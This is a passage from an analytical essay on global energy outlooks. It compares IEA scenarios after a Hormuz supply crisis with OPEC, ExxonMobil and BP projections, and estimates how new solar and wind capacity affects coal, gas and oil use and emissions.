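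The IEA had already slowed the early part of that decline in its 2025 Outlook. *The Return of Realism in Global Oil Forecasts*, a critique of that edition by Atkinson and Sieminski, reports that coal demand under stated policies was 10% higher in 2035 than in the 2024 edition, but only 2% higher in 2050. It also reports that coal use falls by less than 22% by 2050 under current policies. In the 2023 version of the Net Zero Scenario, coal use falls by about 90% by 2050.

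Electrification alone does little to reduce coal use, since most coal is already used to generate electricity. Replacing a gas boiler with a heat pump may even cause a nearby coal plant to run more. Coal use falls when other plants generate the electricity instead, so coal is the fuel that the 12,000 GW could affect most directly. Electricity can also replace coal in steelmaking where there is enough scrap to melt. Making new iron without coal usually takes gas or hydrogen, and hydrogen made with electricity is still expensive.

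### Gas

The world uses a little over 4,200 billion cubic metres of gas a year. Power plants burn about 40% of it, and factories and buildings use most of the rest.

Heat pumps can replace gas boilers in homes and in many factories that need only moderate heat. Batteries and solar panels can replace gas plants on summer evenings, but much less easily during a calm, dark week in January. Fertilizer makers need gas for its hydrogen as well as its heat. They could get hydrogen by splitting water with electricity, but that would cost much more in most places.

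Atkinson and Sieminski calculate that the IEA's 2025 edition raised projected gas demand in 2035 under stated policies by 9%, from about 4,400 bcm in the 2024 edition to around 4,800 bcm. The new figure is roughly 13% more than the world uses now. They describe demand in this scenario as growing until 2050. That seems doubtful, because they put the upward revision for 2050 at only 6%, and the 2024 edition had demand nearly flat from 2035 to 2050. A peak around 2035 followed by a slight decline fits their percentages better.

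In the 2025 edition, gas demand under current policies keeps growing, to about 5,600 billion cubic metres (bcm) in 2050. In the 2023 version of the Net Zero Scenario, it falls to about 900 bcm.

The crisis could reduce or increase gas demand. Gas prices in Asia have soared twice in five years, and some importers there may decide not to depend on LNG. But before the war, companies were building enough LNG plants to add about 300 bcm a year of export capacity by 2030, more than twice what normally passes through Hormuz. If most of those plants open and the Gulf's exports recover, gas could become cheap again, and buyers who turned to coal this year might return.

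### Oil

The world used about 100 million barrels of oil a day in 2024, not counting biofuels. Birol put transport's share of oil use at 45%, according to Fortune. He probably meant road vehicles alone, because planes and ships bring the total closer to 60%. Chemical companies use around 15% of oil as a raw material.

Electric motors can already replace gasoline and diesel engines in most cars and buses and a growing number of trucks. Planes are much harder to electrify because a kilogram of jet fuel holds about 12 kWh and a kilogram of battery about 0.3 kWh. An electric motor wastes less energy, but the batteries for a long flight would still weigh far more than the plane could lift. In plastics, the oil becomes part of the product, so cheap electricity can't replace it, although recycling and lighter packaging can reduce how much oil factories need.

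| Scenario | Oil demand in 2035 (mb/d) | Oil demand in 2050 (mb/d) | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current Policies, 2025 edition | about 105 | 113 | None by 2050 |
| Stated Policies | just over 101 (2026 edition) | about 97 (2025 edition) | Around 2030 |
| Additional Response Case, 2026 edition | 97 | 85 | Before 2035 |
| Net Zero, 2023 version | not given | about 24 | Already past |

The 105 mb/d figure assumes steady growth from 2024 to 2050. The table combines figures from different editions, which should matter little for the two exploratory scenarios because Evans found that the main scenarios changed little in 2026. The oil figures support this. After the largest supply shock in history, the IEA's stated-policies projection for 2035 rose slightly from about 100 mb/d in the 2025 edition.

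That is hard to reconcile with Birol's own account of the crisis. *The Energy World Will Never Be the Same* (Worland, 2026) quotes him as saying he could see no "credible pathway" back to the prewar energy world. The scenarios may have changed so little because they count policies, and most governments have had only a few months to adopt new ones. Emergency measures such as keeping offices warmer can also end when prices fall. Evans reports that renewables become the world's largest source of energy only in the early 2040s.

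### If countries respond more strongly

The IEA added the Additional Response Case to the 2026 edition to explore a bigger change. In this case, governments worried about energy security speed up electrification, improve efficiency and reduce their dependence on imported fuel. Oil demand in 2035 is 4.4 mb/d (a little over 4%) lower than under stated policies, and gas demand is more than 300 bcm lower. Electric vehicles displace more than 11 mb/d of oil by then.

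This response would cut gas demand by nearly three times the Gulf's normal LNG exports. But if demand under stated policies is still around 4,800 bcm in 2035, the world would still use about 4,500 bcm after the cut, more than it uses now. Oil demand would fall only slightly by 2035. It would fall more after that, as drivers scrap old cars, reaching 85 mb/d in 2050.

Trade changes much more than consumption. Headwaters Wire's *IEA says Hormuz crisis likely to leave lasting marks on energy sector* (2026) apparently describes the same case, in which the risks to shipping last for years. The oil that has to pass through the Strait of Hormuz falls from 20 million barrels a day before the crisis to 8.5 million in 2030 and less than 2 million in 2035.

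Lower demand can explain only a small part of that 18 mb/d drop. Even if the whole 4.4 mb/d reduction in demand came out of shipments through Hormuz, at least 13 mb/d would have to come from other producers or leave the Gulf by another route. The Middle East remains the largest oil exporter in this case, so new pipelines must carry much of that oil. Countries could therefore become much safer from another closure of the strait without cutting their oil use by much.

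In *IEA Sees Permanent Change in Energy Use, Mixed Prospects for Fossil Fuels*, Beer (2026) found that fossil fuel demand falls only incrementally in four of the five futures the IEA describes. A much steeper decline would need something close to the Net Zero Scenario.

### Emissions and warming

Evans reports that the world's CO2 emissions might have peaked in 2025. That may seem odd in a year of record coal use, and the IEA's mid-year update also forecasts that emissions from power plants will rise by 1% in 2026 before leveling off in 2027. But lower oil and gas use can outweigh the extra coal:

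- Burning coal releases nearly 16 billion tonnes of CO2 a year, so a 1.2% rise adds about 190 million tonnes.
- If gas use falls by 1%, emissions fall by nearly 80 million tonnes.
- Burning 1 mb/d less oil for a year saves about 157 million tonnes.

Oil use would therefore have to fall by only about 0.7 mb/d, less than 1%, for total emissions to be lower than in 2025. That is plausible with oil so expensive. But for 2025 to remain the peak, emissions also have to stay lower after oil supplies recover. Under current policies, rising oil and gas use could easily push emissions to a new record.

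A peak would not stop the warming, because CO2 stays in the atmosphere for centuries and temperatures rise roughly in line with the total that people have emitted. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimates about 0.45°C of warming for each 1,000 billion tonnes. Burning fossil fuels and industrial processes release about 38 billion tonnes a year. If that stayed constant for the rest of the century, it would add:

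38 × 74 ÷ 1,000 × 0.45 ≈ 1.3°C

The world has already warmed by about 1.4°C, so the total would be about 2.7°C. This simple estimate is in the middle of the IEA's range for current and stated policies, which Headwaters Wire gives as 2.5°C to 2.9°C. The range was unchanged from the 2025 edition.

Evans puts the expected warming at 2.4°C or more. This lower figure may come from the Additional Response Case or from rounding. Either way, a stronger response to the crisis probably makes little difference to the temperature in 2100 unless governments do much more than the IEA assumes in that scenario.

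### OPEC, the oil companies and the critics

OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, expects much higher oil demand than the IEA does. Its *World Oil Outlook 2025* projects that demand will rise from about 104 million barrels a day in 2024 to 123 million in 2050. OPEC's figures include biofuels and the IEA's long-term figures don't, so comparing the changes in demand is safer than comparing the totals.

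Oil companies disagree about future oil demand. ExxonMobil's 2025 outlook projects that demand will level off after 2030 and stay above 100 million barrels a day (mb/d) until 2050. BP's main 2025 projection, called Current Trajectory, has demand peaking around 2030 and dropping to about 83 mb/d in 2050.

| Projection | Approximate change in oil demand, 2024–2050 (mb/d) |
|---|---|
| OPEC (2025) | +19 |
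| IEA, Current Policies (2025) | +13 |
| ExxonMobil (2025) | about level |
| IEA, Stated Policies (2025) | −3 |
| IEA, Additional Response Case (2026) | −15 |
| BP, Current Trajectory (2025) | almost −20 |

Everything in the table except the Additional Response Case predates the crisis. All these organizations have interests in the outcome. OPEC's members need customers for their oil, while most of the IEA's members are importers. BP also sells oil, but its projection is lower than the IEA's, so commercial interest doesn't fully explain the differences.

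**Electric vehicles.** Cars account for much of the 22 mb/d gap between OPEC's projection and the Stated Policies Scenario. OPEC expects the world to have about 2.9 billion vehicles in 2050, more than 70% of them with combustion engines. If half of all vehicles were electric instead, there would be at least 600 million fewer conventional ones. By the earlier calculation, 100 million electric cars save about 1.6 mb/d, so 600 million would save close to 10 mb/d, almost half of the gap. The true saving would be somewhat smaller, because conventional cars will also become more efficient.

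OPEC's forecast for the share of cars with combustion engines in 2050 looks too high. If cars last about 16 years, most of those on the road in 2050 will have been sold new after 2034. Electric cars already make up more than a quarter of sales, so their share of sales would have to stop growing almost immediately for them to make up less than 30% of the fleet in 2050. That could happen in some countries, but probably not worldwide.

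Atkinson and Sieminski argue the opposite in a critique for the National Center for Energy Analytics (NCEA), an American think tank that argues for continued investment in oil and gas. Atkinson used to lead the IEA's work on oil markets, and Sieminski ran the US government's energy statistics agency. They say that electric vehicle adoption is slowing, governments are weakening their support, and forecasts have consistently been too optimistic. They are right about a slowdown in the United States but wrong about the world as a whole, as the sales figures given earlier show.

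Atkinson and Sieminski have a better point when they object that no IEA scenario properly models a severe disruption to mineral supplies. China dominates the processing of several metals that battery makers need, and the Hormuz crisis shows how damaging dependence on one route can be. However, people who already own electric cars can keep driving them if battery exports stop, whereas drivers of conventional cars need fuel every week.

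OPEC expects petrochemicals and aviation each to add more than 4 mb/d to oil demand by 2050, and electric cars don't affect either. ExxonMobil estimated in 2024 that oil demand would still be 85 mb/d in 2050 if every new car sold in 2035 were electric, though its estimate assumes that other uses of oil keep growing. In late 2025 the IEA described chemical raw materials as the largest source of growth in oil demand, but also reported that the industry was using much less of them than expected.

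**Growth in poorer countries.** Indians use about 1.4 barrels of oil per person a year, compared with more than 20 for Americans. OPEC expects India's demand to grow by about 8 million barrels a day by 2050, which would raise its use to only about 3 barrels per person a year. But the projection requires many Indians to buy gasoline cars and motorcycles when electric ones may be cheaper. Birol said in 2025 that the future of oil depends especially on how transport electrifies outside China and Europe, and the IEA's critics roughly agree.

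Atkinson and Sieminski present China and India as proof that developing countries need fossil fuels. They say China has increased its use of renewable energy 17-fold since 2000 and India sixfold, yet both still get well over 90% of their energy from fossil fuels. That share is too high for China, where government statistics put non-fossil sources at about 20% of the total in 2024. Their broader claim is stronger. They repeat Fressoz's point that new energy has mostly added to the old, and report that coal, oil and gas use all reached records in 2025.

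### Why the argument matters to oil producers

Oil fields produce less each year as they empty, so companies have to keep investing just to hold production steady. Atkinson and Sieminski calculate that exploration spending would have to rise by a total of $750 billion over ten years to supply the oil in the Current Policies Scenario. Even meeting the nearly flat demand in the Stated Policies Scenario would take an increase of $300 billion.

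Oil companies that invest for growing demand will lose money on some fields if drivers switch to electric cars. If companies invest for falling demand and it keeps growing, prices will rise until some people can't afford the fuel. High prices would also encourage more drivers to switch, so a lasting shortage is less likely than it was when drivers had no alternative.

Mark Mills, the NCEA's executive director, co-wrote the mistaken 1999 Forbes article described earlier. His think tank may still be right about oil, but forecasts from the IEA's critics need as much scrutiny as the agency's own.

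### The return of the Current Policies Scenario

The IEA published a Current Policies Scenario in its Outlooks through 2019 and dropped it in 2020. For the next five editions, its scenarios assumed that governments would carry out at least some plans that weren't yet in force. According to Evans and Viisainen, the 2024 edition projected that demand for each of the three fossil fuels would peak by 2030 and then decline because of clean electricity and greater efficiency.

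In July 2025 Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, said that the United States would either change how the IEA worked or leave it, and he dismissed the idea that oil demand would soon peak. Four months later, the agency restored the Current Policies Scenario, in which oil demand doesn't peak before 2050. Atkinson and Sieminski mention the American pressure and say that many other organizations, including their own think tank, had made similar criticisms.

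The timing suggests the pressure mattered, but it doesn't prove that the IEA changed its analysis to please Washington. The IEA had good reasons to bring the scenario back. Congress was withdrawing support for wind, solar and electric cars, and several governments were reconsidering plans to ban new gasoline cars. Readers could reasonably want to know what would happen without policies that might never take effect. The IEA also kept the Net Zero Scenario, which its American critics dislike even more.

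The 2025 edition dropped another scenario, Announced Pledges, in which governments keep all their climate promises. That left a gap between existing policies and a path to net zero. The Additional Response Case partly fills that gap, though it is based on energy security rather than climate promises.

The gap in oil demand between the current-policies and stated-policies scenarios grows from about 4 mb/d in 2035 to 16 mb/d in 2050. Birol's 12,000 GW forecast covers only the next ten years, so whichever scenario he used, it reveals little about the later decades, when the dispute over oil matters most.

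### Can fossil fuel use stay flat while the world adds 12,000 GW?

Over the past decade the world added about 5,000 GW, and its use of coal, oil and gas still grew. Whether the next 12,000 GW reduces fossil fuel use depends on what people do with the electricity. At the 13% capacity factor used earlier, 1 GW of solar panels generates about 1.14 TWh a year. The table compares four uses for that electricity.

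| Use of 1.14 TWh of solar power | Fuel saved in a year | CO2 avoided (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Coal plants run less | 430,000 tonnes of coal | about 1 million |
| Gas plants run less | 0.2 bcm of gas | about 460,000 |
| 440,000 electric cars replace gasoline cars | 2.5 million barrels of oil | about 900,000 |
| New data centers or air conditioners | None | None |

Most new electricity has so far gone to uses like those in the last row. These uses benefit people, and without the solar panels, coal might have supplied them. But they don't reduce the amount of fuel the world burns today.

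The earlier estimates for the 12,000 GW imply that generation from coal and gas would fall by about 7% over the decade if electricity demand grew by 3% a year, and rise by about 8% if demand grew by 3.6% a year. It would stay flat if demand grew by about 3.3% a year. The 2025 Outlook implies growth of about 3.1% a year to 2035, while the IEA's forecast to 2030 is 3.6% a year. Fossil generation can therefore reasonably be expected to stay roughly flat, with a small rise about as likely as a small fall.

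Even the 7% fall would reduce total fossil fuel use by only about 2%, because power plants burn about a third of the world's fossil fuels. If oil demand grew to 105 mb/d in 2035, as under current policies, the extra oil would offset nearly all of that reduction.

Fossil fuel use would fall more clearly if electricity demand grew more slowly and companies still built all the plants. If demand grew at the past decade's rate of 2.7% a year, generation from coal and gas would fall by about 14%. More efficient air conditioners and motors could help slow demand growth. A recession could too, but companies would then probably cancel some of the plants.

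Replacing oil and gas outside power plants would also help cut fossil fuel use. But electric cars and heat pumps raise electricity demand, so power plants would at first burn more fuel, offsetting some of the savings, unless builders add enough clean capacity to meet that demand.

China matters most for coal. Its electricity consumption is growing by about 520 TWh a year, which requires roughly 560 TWh of extra generation to allow for losses. The solar panels and wind turbines that China added in 2025 can generate about 680 TWh a year at the capacity factors used earlier, or around 630 TWh after curtailment. This is enough to meet the growth and let coal plants run slightly less.

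If China's additions fell by half, the new solar and wind farms would supply only about 315 TWh of the 560 TWh. New dams and reactors might supply another 70 TWh. Coal and gas plants would have to generate the remaining 175 TWh. If coal plants generated all of it, China would burn about 65 million tonnes more coal each year than the year before.
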